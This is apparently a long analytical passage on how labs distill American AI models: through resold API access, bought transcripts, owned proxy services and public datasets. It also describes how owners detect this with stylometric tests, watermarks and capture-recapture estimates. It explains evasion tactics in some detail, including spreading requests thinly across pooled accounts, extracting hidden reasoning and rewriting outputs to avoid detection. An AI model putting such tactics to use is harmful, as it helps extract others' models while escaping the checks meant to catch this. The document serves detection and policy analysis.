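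OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose owners permit distillation. Customers have to switch it on, so it doesn't stop those who intend to break the rules. A lab can also run open-source routing software, such as LiteLLM, on its own machines, so that no outsider holds the records linking the pieces of a campaign. CNAS's worry about aggregators is based more on how they work than on any documented campaign.

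### Transfer stations

Transfer stations make a business of hiding their customers, which aggregators do only as a side effect. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the market in a study that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May 2026. Suppliers obtain accounts, foreign phone numbers and means of payment. The stations pool the accounts, take payment through WeChat or Alipay, and pass requests on from servers abroad. Their customers are programmers, students, professors, companies and smaller resellers.

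Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic bans one station's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement station can open within hours. CNAS found that the top Claude reseller on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and that CloseAI, a large station, lists bans among its ordinary operating costs.

Stations usually charge about one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and Qian puts the discount at 70 to 90 percent. Chinese developers explain the low prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals". The first meal is the markup on access that stations get cheaply by sharing out flat-rate subscriptions, reselling unused allowances and sometimes using accounts paid for with stolen cards. The second is cheating customers, by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheaper one, or by inflating the token count.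 The third is the log of customers' prompts and the model's answers, which the station can keep and sell.

Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 of these services for *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) to see whether they supplied the models they advertised. In one test that Qian cites, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical benchmark, while Google's own service scored almost 84 percent. A lab that distills through such a service may therefore pay for Claude but train on a weaker model's outputs.

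The audit also found the 17 services in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the researchers worked in places, such as China, where some American models are not sold. So a good deal of the traffic does come from ordinary customers. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House misread the proxy networks as something a few labs designed for extraction, when a much larger public market built them.

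This mixture matters more to a model's owner than the false names do. The owner still receives every prompt and can see the station's accounts and servers, but it can't see which customer sent each prompt. Suppose a station handles 1,000,000 requests a day through 20,000 accounts, and a lab buys 20,000 of those requests. If the station spreads them evenly, each account carries one of the lab's requests and 49 from other people, so no account looks like a distiller's. The owner can find the campaign only by comparing prompts across accounts, which works badly if the prompts are varied.

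Several labs may also share one network, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did. The same networks serve people with different purposes. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

Attribution is harder when users share a pool of accounts. A company that attributes the whole pool to one lab may count other people's exchanges as that lab's. A small campaign can also go unnoticed beside a large one, because investigators who have attributed most of a pool's traffic to Alibaba have less reason to examine the rest.

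Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, concludes from Qian's study that the market would survive even if every lab stopped using it, because ordinary customers finance it and the logs are "just a happy by-product". He expects anything short of a general ban on access to have little effect on the market, though he thinks penalties aimed at particular labs could deter those labs.

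### Transcripts bought second-hand

A lab that buys logs of a model's conversations can get training data without sending the model any requests. Anthropic says that SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from third-party vendors, and that these came from applications and routing services that had recorded and sold their users' sessions.

Anthropic would have seen these sessions when they took place, but the users were real people doing real work. One outside company later sold the transcripts to another. Tom's Hardware notes that this makes the practice much harder to stop, because the users may have been entirely legitimate. Anthropic has no account worth banning unless it can identify the intermediary that keeps the logs.

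Anthropic has not explained how it found out about SenseTime. Most likely, SenseTime's engineers used Claude for programming and, in doing so, described the operation to the model they were copying. If they had used a different coding assistant, Anthropic might not have detected the operation.

It is still unclear how common the trade is. Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that cheap access only attracts customers and that the profit comes from the logs. Qian calls systematic harvesting and sale unverified, but later says that users' data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets. The study's evidence supports the more cautious wording. Anthropic's September report strengthens the case by naming a buyer, but it gives no vendor, price or number of transcripts.

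A buyer of transcripts can't choose the questions and usually gets only what the user saw, without the model's full reasoning. The transcripts can still be useful. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned to carry out tasks on websites from recordings of a stronger model. It completed 41.5 percent of the test tasks when the recordings included the stronger model's reasoning and 33.6 percent when they left it out. When the reasoning was cut off partway, it completed 31.0 percent with longer fragments and 26.8 percent with shorter ones. A buyer may therefore do better to delete incomplete reasoning than to train on it.

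*The Distillation Game* (2026) found that student models learned less from summarized reasoning than from full traces, but still learned a worthwhile amount. This suggests that summarizing Claude's reasoning reduces the value of stolen transcripts but doesn't eliminate it.

### A reseller that belongs to a lab

MiniMax apparently found a way to get such logs without buying them. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious link to MiniMax and does not disclose its owner. If so, customers pay MiniMax for access to Claude and GPT while supplying it with training data.

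A transfer station owned by a lab would look to Anthropic like any other, a group of suspicious accounts sending varied requests. Anthropic could ban the accounts for breaking its regional rules and never learn that a lab owned the service. The requests would not reveal the owner, because the customers sending them would not know who it was.

Anthropic infers the purpose from the service's list of models, which includes only Anthropic's and OpenAI's and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. This is rather weak evidence, because any reseller in China might offer only the American models that are hard to get there, when customers can buy Chinese models openly and cheaply. The link between MiniMax and the shell company would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published what it knows about the link. It also has not said how many exchanges passed through the service or how many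 of them MiniMax used in training.

### A lab's own customers

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi could get natural prompts from their own users, without a reseller. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed users' requests as they came in, while Xiaomi replayed saved sessions later.

The labs could choose which customers' requests to use. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then relayed a selection of those users' requests to Opus. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and later extended it. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that the trial was partly a way to collect sessions from foreign developers. The timing is at best weak evidence of this, because a company that just wanted users for a new model would run the same promotion.

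Such prompts vary widely, and Xiaomi's users alone wrote in at least a dozen languages. Moonshot relayed fewer than six requests per account per day, and most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic can't tell from any one of these requests that the person typing it believes they are talking to Kimi.

Some of the content supports Anthropic's claim that the customers didn't know where their requests were going. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military according to Anthropic, loaded footage data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu into what looked like Kimi. DeepSeek relayed the work of an IT operator whose session contained live credentials for a Russian government database. People in these jobs are unlikely to have chosen to send such material to an American company. All of this comes from Anthropic, though, which has not released the requests.

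Moonshot and DeepSeek also made their activity more conspicuous by getting Claude to write out hidden reasoning from earlier sessions, using the coded references to it that Claude's API returns. A lab content with the visible answers could skip this step, and its relayed requests would be very hard to tell from a reseller's normal traffic.

### Public datasets and copies of copies

Anyone can also download conversations that other people have posted. Qian found several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning outputs, of unclear origin, on Hugging Face. Anthropic might have noticed whoever collected the outputs, but downloading them from Hugging Face doesn't go through Anthropic's servers, and one dataset can train any number of student models.

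These datasets show that the material is available, but Qian does not claim that a major lab has trained on them. Their unknown origin is also a problem for serious buyers. Claude normally hides its raw reasoning, so a file labeled as Claude's reasoning may contain summaries, the results of an extraction attack, or text from another model.

A student model can itself be distilled. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distill that developer's model. If the first student is open for anyone to download, a second lab can run it on its own computers and generate as many answers as it likes. The American company sees at most the first campaign, and the second may not break the terms of the model it uses.

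### How small a campaign can be

Detected campaigns have involved hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges, but researchers have taught models useful skills with far fewer. In the s1 experiment in early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. LIMO, by Yixin Ye and colleagues, got similar results that winter with 817 examples.

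These results are easy to overinterpret because the Qwen model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and the examples mainly trained it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. The s1 team had also collected Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions before choosing the best 1,000, so Google received many more requests than the final set suggests.

Results with newer teacher models have been mixed. In *The Distillation Game*, a small Llama model solved under 1 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, before training. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score to 3.4 percent, while training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. Traces helped much less on the harder MATH benchmark, where the model scored 11.3 percent with final answers alone and between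 12.1 and 16.3 percent with traces. The near-zero starting score on GSM8K suggests that part of the gain there came from learning how to set out an answer.

Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its September report collected. It doesn't say how many exchanges it used. The number is below about 400,000 if the comparison includes Xiaomi's campaign, but it could be anywhere below 151 million if Anthropic meant only Alibaba's.

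The size of a real training set in tokens can be roughly converted into a number of exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. It also cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. At those lengths, 6.4 billion tokens would be about 260,000 to 680,000 exchanges.

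A third of the data the three labs extracted is 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set, although CNAS uses the same figures to argue that it is larger "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to less than 4 billion tokens, so its campaign, as Anthropic measured it, was smaller than R1's set.

A lab that ran 100 accounts and sent 13 requests a day from each, Xiaomi's average, would collect 1,300 exchanges a day.

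| Collection | Exchanges | Time needed at 1,300 a day |
|---|---|---|
| s1's final training set | 1,000 | Less than a day |
| All the answers s1 collected from Gemini | About 59,000 | About 6 weeks |
| Google's disclosed case | Over 100,000 | About 11 weeks |
| A set the size of R1's fine-tuning data | 260,000–680,000 | About 7 to 17 months |
| MiniMax, as disclosed in February | Over 13 million | 27 years |
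| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | About 320 years |

A patient lab could therefore gather enough to teach a particular skill, and perhaps enough for a general fine-tuning set, without using any account more than an office worker might. It could not do what Alibaba did this way, and the teacher model may be out of date before the collection is finished. MiniMax evidently cared about having the latest model, since it quickly switched to a new Claude model.

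A company that wants a model to do one job well, such as reviewing contracts or checking chip designs, doesn't need to collect as many responses or collect them as quickly. It could spread a few thousand requests over a few dozen accounts, or buy that many transcripts instead of sending any requests itself. The smallest total that any company has published for a whole campaign is Google's 100,000 prompts, which is a hundred times the size of s1's training set.

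## Evidence from outside the traffic: tests on finished models and government intelligence

A distillation campaign that leaves little trace in a company's logs may still be detectable in the model it helped to train. Outsiders can query that model and look for patterns typical of the suspected teacher model. If the company hid a watermark in its own model's output, it can check the new model for signs of that watermark. Governments may also have evidence from informants and intercepted messages, but they seldom publish it.

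### Models that give the wrong name

Some Chinese models generate responses that identify them as Claude. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert explains this as a by-product of supervised fine-tuning. A model that learns to predict the next token also learns which tokens tend to occur together, so it can pick up the teacher model's name and stock phrases. Lambert thinks the name probably comes from training on Claude's hidden reasoning. If so, these responses are some evidence that someone extracted that reasoning.

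*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) attempts to measure such slips. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's training, to make models contradict their stated identity, and also compared answers across models. By these measures, most models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. But some of the jailbreaks involved role-play or strong hints, which the researchers admit can produce false slips.

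A model can also learn the name "Claude" from chatbot conversations that people have posted online, so a model that calls itself Claude should be tested further before anyone concludes that it was distilled. A careful lab can quickly delete every mention of "Claude" from its training data, so a model that gets its own name right may still have been distilled from Claude.

### Recognizing a teacher by its grammar

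Comparing the wording of two models' answers works poorly because any two models that solve the same algebra problem will use many of the same words. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found both this comparison and perplexity, a measure of how poorly one model predicts another's text, too unreliable to identify a teacher. Patterns in the order of parts of speech worked better, with accuracy above the 20 percent expected from guessing, but still produced many errors.

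*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a test called SCOUT. An auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect model and to several candidate teachers. Software replaces each word in the responses with its part of speech, so that "The train leaves the station" becomes determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. It then counts every run of three to five labels, averages each candidate's counts into a profile, and drops the 15 percent of patterns that differ least between candidates.

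The software then measures how far the suspect's answers are from each profile. Some candidates write so generically that almost any text looks close to them, so SCOUT corrects for this with the score

Z(S, T) = average over prompts i of [dᵢ(S, T) − mᵢ(T)] / s(T)

where dᵢ(S, T) is the distance between suspect S's answer to prompt i and candidate T's profile, mᵢ(T) is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and s(T) is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest score is the best match. If its lead over the runner-up is too small, the auditor gives no verdict.

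Further training doesn't necessarily erase the pattern. Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from two small Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek's R1. Other groups had trained the descendants further, mostly by reinforcement learning. SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve models, on two sets of math prompts and two of conversation prompts. On one of the math sets, five prompts were enough to get an average of 10.7 of the twelve right, and 100 to get all of them right.

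An older method, DistillDetect, compares the suspect model with a copy from before the distillation. It also got all twelve right on math, but it got none right on one conversation set and four on the other. An outsider could easily use a copy from after the distillation by mistake, and with such a copy the method got only three right on math.

To measure false positives, the researchers trained 19 small student models for each subject. They tested the students with the real teacher among the candidates and again without it, so any teacher identified in the second test was a false positive.

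| Method | Math: teacher correctly named | Math: false accusations | Conversation: teacher correctly named | Conversation: false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Part-of-speech classifier from *Who Taught You That?* | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| A language model acting as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

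Zero false positives in 19 is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged 15 percent of innocent models would still make no mistakes on 19 of them about one time in twenty. These students also had no further training after fine-tuning. The test on R1's descendants required the auditor to choose a candidate every time, so the false-positive rate has not been measured for models that have had the further training a commercial lab would give them.

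SCOUT also named the exact teacher much less often when the researchers added sibling models to the candidates. Alibaba's campaign targeted both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so a test on Qwen might point to Claude without separating the two. Labs also mix teachers. Jang and colleagues found traces of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one model that had learned from both, but they already knew which teachers to look for. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) instead compares how probable each sentence is under different models. Its method could tell a true teacher from a false one "to some extent", but the paper left the question of which of several teachers supplied a given skill to future work.

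Nobody in these experiments tried to hide the distillation. A lab could try to do so by having its own model rewrite the collected answers before training on them, and Jang and colleagues leave rewriting and deliberate evasion to future work. They also found that later fine-tuning can make it impossible to identify an earlier teacher model with current methods.

### Marks planted in the answers

A watermark gives the owner something more definite to look for. At every step, the usual scheme uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the model's vocabulary anew into a green list and a red list. The model then picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

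Student models can inherit this bias. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can learn to produce watermarked text but lose this ability when fine-tuned on normal text. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues called the effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They could tell with high confidence whether a model had been trained on watermarked text, but found this difficult with ordinary text. A later account in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. A model not trained on watermarked text would produce such a strong result less than once in 100,000 tests.

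The trouble is that pushing a model toward green tokens makes its answers worse, because some green tokens are bad choices. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduce this cost by using a small stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives token t a probability of q, and all the green tokens together have probability L, the teacher's preference for t changes in proportion to

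- q(1 − L) if t is green
- −qL if t is red

If L is 0.7, a green token with a probability of 0.6 gets a push of 0.18, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.0003. The older scheme would push both equally, but the new one mostly pushes words the student is likely to learn.

To test a suspect, the owner has it continue n different pieces of text by one token and records the share g of green tokens. When half the vocabulary is green, an innocent model should score about 0.5, and the p-value is at most

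exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If the suspect model picks green 52 percent of the time, about 5,800 pieces of text give a p-value of 0.01, and about 17,300 give a p-value of one in a million.

In the main experiment, a teacher model with 7 billion parameters answered 7,473 school math problems, and student models with about 3 billion parameters learned from its answers. At equal teacher accuracy, the new method reached a p-value of 0.01 and the older watermark reached 0.09. Neither result is strong enough for a public accusation. An owner who tested 50 innocent models and accused any with a p-value below 0.01 could have up to a 40 percent chance of accusing at least one. A stronger mark would lower the p-value, but the teacher would make more mistakes.

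The signal also fades as a student's training data contains fewer marked answers. This matters because Xu and colleagues expect companies to mark only requests that already look suspicious, to avoid giving ordinary customers worse answers. A company that did this would never mark the answers sent to a campaign it hadn't noticed. Fingerprints would help to prove what happened to the data from known campaigns, but would do little to reveal unknown ones. Marking every answer would solve this, but would give every customer worse answers.

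### What a match leaves open

If a new Chinese model tests positive for training on Claude's outputs, its developer may have run 5,000 fake accounts, bought transcripts from a transfer station or downloaded a dataset that somebody else had posted. The text and the traces it leaves could be the same in each case. The model might also have been trained on the outputs of another model that had learned from Claude. A model's owner could narrow down where the text came from by using a different secret key for each route, such as its own API and each cloud platform. But the cloud platforms would have to cooperate, and a transcript sold by a legitimate customer would still point to that customer's route.

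Positive results can't be converted into a number of campaigns either. Anthropic says that Alibaba used one set of reasoning collected from Claude for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, so three positive models could come from one campaign, and a single positive model could contain data from several. A positive result also doesn't prove wrongdoing, since developers of open research models such as OLMo 2 have disclosed that they trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

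A negative result is even weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher model does not show that the developer never used it, and they want auditors to weigh any match alongside independent evidence of where the data came from.

### What the US agencies publish

The NSA, CISA and FBI could in principle supply that evidence. For each of the six companies in their September advisory, they give a rough period, a list of American models and the skills the company wanted. In several cases they also name the student model. For example, they say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2, and that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding and agent skills.

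Request logs alone would not normally show which student model received the data. The agencies either have sources inside the companies, have access to their communications, inferred it from timing, or learned it from something an engineer mentioned while using an American model. They don't say which. They publish no documents, account records or exchange counts for individual companies, and they give no level of confidence for each attribution. The DeepSeek entry cites only DeepSeek's own technical report, for the cost of training V3.

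An intelligence agency has an ordinary reason to withhold details, since they could expose a source. The American AI companies may also have supplied much of the material. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities, so an agency that agrees with Anthropic hasn't necessarily reached that finding independently. StepFun is the most interesting entry because it is missing from Anthropic's lists, so the agencies may have relied on another American company or on their own collection.

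### Checking the agencies' dates

Outsiders can't check the agencies' sources, but they can compare the agencies' dates with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024, and Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* dates R1 to January 2025. Ten of the twelve teacher models are easy to identify.

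| Teacher | Released | Available before R1? | Available by the end of June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
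| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", presumably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, though no OpenAI product has either name.

Only two of the ten teacher models the agencies list existed when R1 came out, and neither is a reasoning model. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy if DeepSeek wanted reasoning in late 2024. The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may be right, but most of the teachers they list came out too late to have contributed to V3, and they don't estimate the missing cost.

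A more charitable reading is that the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 families. DeepSeek kept those names for later versions, two of which, R1-0528 and V3.1, have been evaluated by NIST, the US standards agency. On this reading, the models from spring 2025 fit. But V3.1 came out in August 2025, a month before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so for that Claude model to fit, the agencies would have to mean a still later DeepSeek version and a period that ended well after mid-2025.

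MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say that it distilled Gemini 3 Pro and other models to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The dates in StepFun's entry fit together better. The newest teacher on its list is GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI dates to 11 December 2025, and the agencies put StepFun's activity between late 2025 and early 2026.

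These look like the mistakes of someone who merged several reports and mixed up the models' dates. The dates are among the few details readers can check, and errors in some of them give readers less reason to trust the rest without evidence.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Anthropic's September report neither confirms it nor rules it out. Fable launched only 37 days before K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For part of that time nobody could use Fable, because Anthropic switched it off after the US government barred non-Americans from it on 12 June. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model.

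Moonshot could have collected enough data quickly. Lambert estimates that fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts, and at its peak Alibaba's operation sent Claude nearly three times that many requests in a day. But Moonshot lacked time to use the data, since fine-tuning comes near the start of a long process of filtering, further training and testing. It could have added some Fable data late, but the agencies would need to explain more than they do to support the word "significant".

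### Evidence that Chinese developers publish themselves

Some distillation is described in public documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for a story that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

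Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that some of the Chinese research is about avoiding detection, and that many of the researchers have ties to the military or the defense industry. Research papers like these show that people distill American models on a far smaller scale than in any published campaign. They reveal little about what companies do in secret, because researchers choose what to publish.

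### How much distillation contributes

The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

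The agencies' inference is weak, since the amount of data a lab collects does not show how much the data improved its model. CNAS argues more carefully that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much on something that didn't work. It also points out that China has a less developed industry for paying experts to write training data, so its labs may depend on American models instead. Anthropic has counts of the exchanges but, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, cannot precisely quantify the gains, which it calls "meaningful" and "substantial".

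*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren Millidge, 2026) gives the most detailed technical case against the importance of distillation. Millidge writes that labs mainly use distilled answers to get a model started, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In that phase a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 this way without any starter examples, though it was less efficient and behaved oddly. Millidge expects that Chinese labs cut off from American models would pay Chinese experts for data, as American companies already pay American ones.

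CNAS and Millidge agree that reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and the lab gives it 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success to learn from is 6 percent. If distilled examples raise the success rate to one in ten, the chance is 99.9 percent. CNAS thinks this head start compounds with every round of training. Millidge replies that getting a first success is seldom the bottleneck, and that building varied problems and reliable checks is harder. He may be right about mathematics but wrong about fields where a lab has made little progress. Lambert, who shares most of Millidge's doubts, thinks distillation probably helps most when a model enters a new domain, and cites a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

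Millidge's argument also leaves out reinforcement learning in which Claude grades the student model's attempts, though Lambert thinks the reported number of such requests is too small to have had much effect.

Judging by Lambert's figures, the effect seems to differ greatly between labs. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects in February, he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the much larger sets collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve theirs. He estimated these at no less than seven times the size of the fine-tuning set for his own team's Olmo 3. He still did not think distillation was a crucial factor, but he wrote this before Anthropic reported the 151 million exchanges by Alibaba.

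Millidge's company, Zyphra, and Lambert's team both train models on other models' outputs, so the two skeptics know the practice first-hand but also have an interest in their conclusion. Anthropic and the US government have an interest in the opposite conclusion.

Estimates differ even on the size of the gap that distillation is supposed to have closed. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Hindustan Times cites Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle, who put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

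Settling the matter would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that no outsider has the model or the data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The pattern of scores can't replace this experiment because it has more than one explanation. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which would make sense if their developers had distilled those skills, but also if they had simply put most of their effort there. A sudden improvement in a Chinese model is therefore not, on its own, evidence of an undetected campaign.

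## Estimating how many campaigns are missed

No AI company, government agency or researcher appears to have published an estimate of how many distillation campaigns go undetected, or of recall, the share of campaigns that are detected. Dividing the number of detected campaigns by recall would give an estimate of the total.

Companies sometimes hint that they may miss campaigns. Anthropic calls Alibaba's operation the largest distillation attack it has "ever measured". Toner told the Senate that the leading companies detect and prevent misuse in general "with mixed success", but gave no rate. Anthropic also reports that it has observed no attempts to distill its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. How reassuring that is depends on the share of campaigns it detects. A company that catches 60 percent of campaigns has a 40 percent chance of missing any given one and, if detections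 are independent, a 16 percent chance of missing both of two.

The closest thing to a performance figure came out on 12 October. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic said distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, and that its safeguards had a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that Anthropic measured the drop on its own platform and sometimes bans a campaign's accounts within two hours of its start.

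Neither figure is a recall rate. A filter that flagged nobody would have no false positives, and Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognizes. Suppose distillers were taking 150 million reasoning tokens a day and Anthropic detected 100 million of them. If the new safeguards cut the detected part to 5 million and didn't affect the rest, Anthropic would measure a drop of 95 percent. The real drop would be 63 percent, and the undetected share would have risen from a third to 91 percent. This example is pessimistic because some of the new restrictions apply to everybody. For one recent model, only the organization that made a request can use the resulting reasoning, which should hinder distillers whether or not Anthropic has noticed them.

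### Comparing two incomplete lists

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake net some, mark them, put them back and net some more. If they marked 100 fish and 10 of the 50 in the second catch carry a mark, then about a fifth of the lake's fish are marked, and the lake holds about 500. This is capture–recapture, and it also works with two lists of campaigns that different people compiled. If one list has n₁ entries, the other has n₂, and m entries appear on both, the estimated total is

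N = n₁ · n₂ / m

With short lists this formula tends to give too high a number, and it gives none at all if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

One could try this method on two public lists of labs. Anthropic's September report names seven labs, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory names six. Five are on both lists: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. The simple formula gives an estimated total of 7 × 6 / 5 = 8.4 labs, and Chapman's gives 8.3. The two lists together already name eight, so less than one lab would be missing. By the same method, Anthropic would catch an estimated 83 percent of distilling labs, because its report names five of the agencies' six.

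The lists don't meet the method's conditions, so this result isn't reassuring. The formula assumes that being on one list makes a lab no more likely to be on the other. But Anthropic shares intelligence with the agencies, so some of the names on their list may have come from Anthropic. Such names increase the overlap without being independent detections, which lowers the estimate. The table shows how removing them from the agencies' list changes the estimate.

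| Shared labs that the agencies knew of only from Anthropic | Agencies' own finds | Of those, also on Anthropic's list | Simple estimate | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | None | 15 |

Nobody outside the agencies knows which row is right. The bottom row is based on a single lab, StepFun, so its figure of 15 isn't very reliable either.

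Even two lists compiled independently would give too low an estimate, because some labs are harder to catch than others. Suppose there are 10 careless labs, each with a 90 percent chance of appearing on each list, and 20 careful ones with a 5 percent chance. Each list will contain about 10 names, and about 8 will be on both. The formula then gives a total of about 12 instead of 30, which leaves out most of the careful labs.

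Some distillers could not appear on either list, even if they were easy to detect. The advisory is about companies based in China, and Anthropic's report covers campaigns it attributed to particular Chinese labs. Google has described attempts from around the world, but neither list would include a campaign run from Toronto or Seoul.

The calculation also counts labs, but the question is about campaigns, and the two lists overlap much less when campaigns are counted. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, while Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek covers 14 days in July 2026. The agencies date Alibaba's to late 2025, while Anthropic dates it to May to July 2026. Only the Moonshot and Zhipu entries clearly overlap in time, and Anthropic gives no dates for MiniMax's proxy service. The simple formula gives 21 campaigns with two matches and 14 with three.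 These estimates are no more reliable than 8.4, because the method also requires that every campaign could have appeared on either list. Anthropic's September report covers what the company has found since February 2026, so it was unlikely to include a campaign that ended in mid-2025.

Finally, the lists record what Anthropic and the agencies published, which may be less than they found. Anthropic's distillation threat groups are numbered from 16001 to 16012, but only seven of those twelve numbers appear in the report, which doesn't explain the numbering. The other five might be labs Anthropic could not name with confidence, cases it merged, or actors it preferred not to discuss. If they are five more labs and StepFun is one of them, Anthropic knew of every lab on the agencies' list, and the formula gives 12. The gap would then come from what Anthropic chose to publish and wouldn't measure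 what it failed to detect.

A shared registry could make the method more useful by supplying better lists, if it recorded who found each campaign independently. With three or more lists, statisticians can also check how strongly pairs of them depend on each other. However many lists there are, the method cannot account for campaigns that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

### Planting test campaigns

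A company can measure its recall directly by staging distillation campaigns against its own models. One team opens accounts under false names, buys access through a transfer station and collects answers as a distiller would, without telling the team that looks for campaigns. The company then counts how many of the staged campaigns the second team found.

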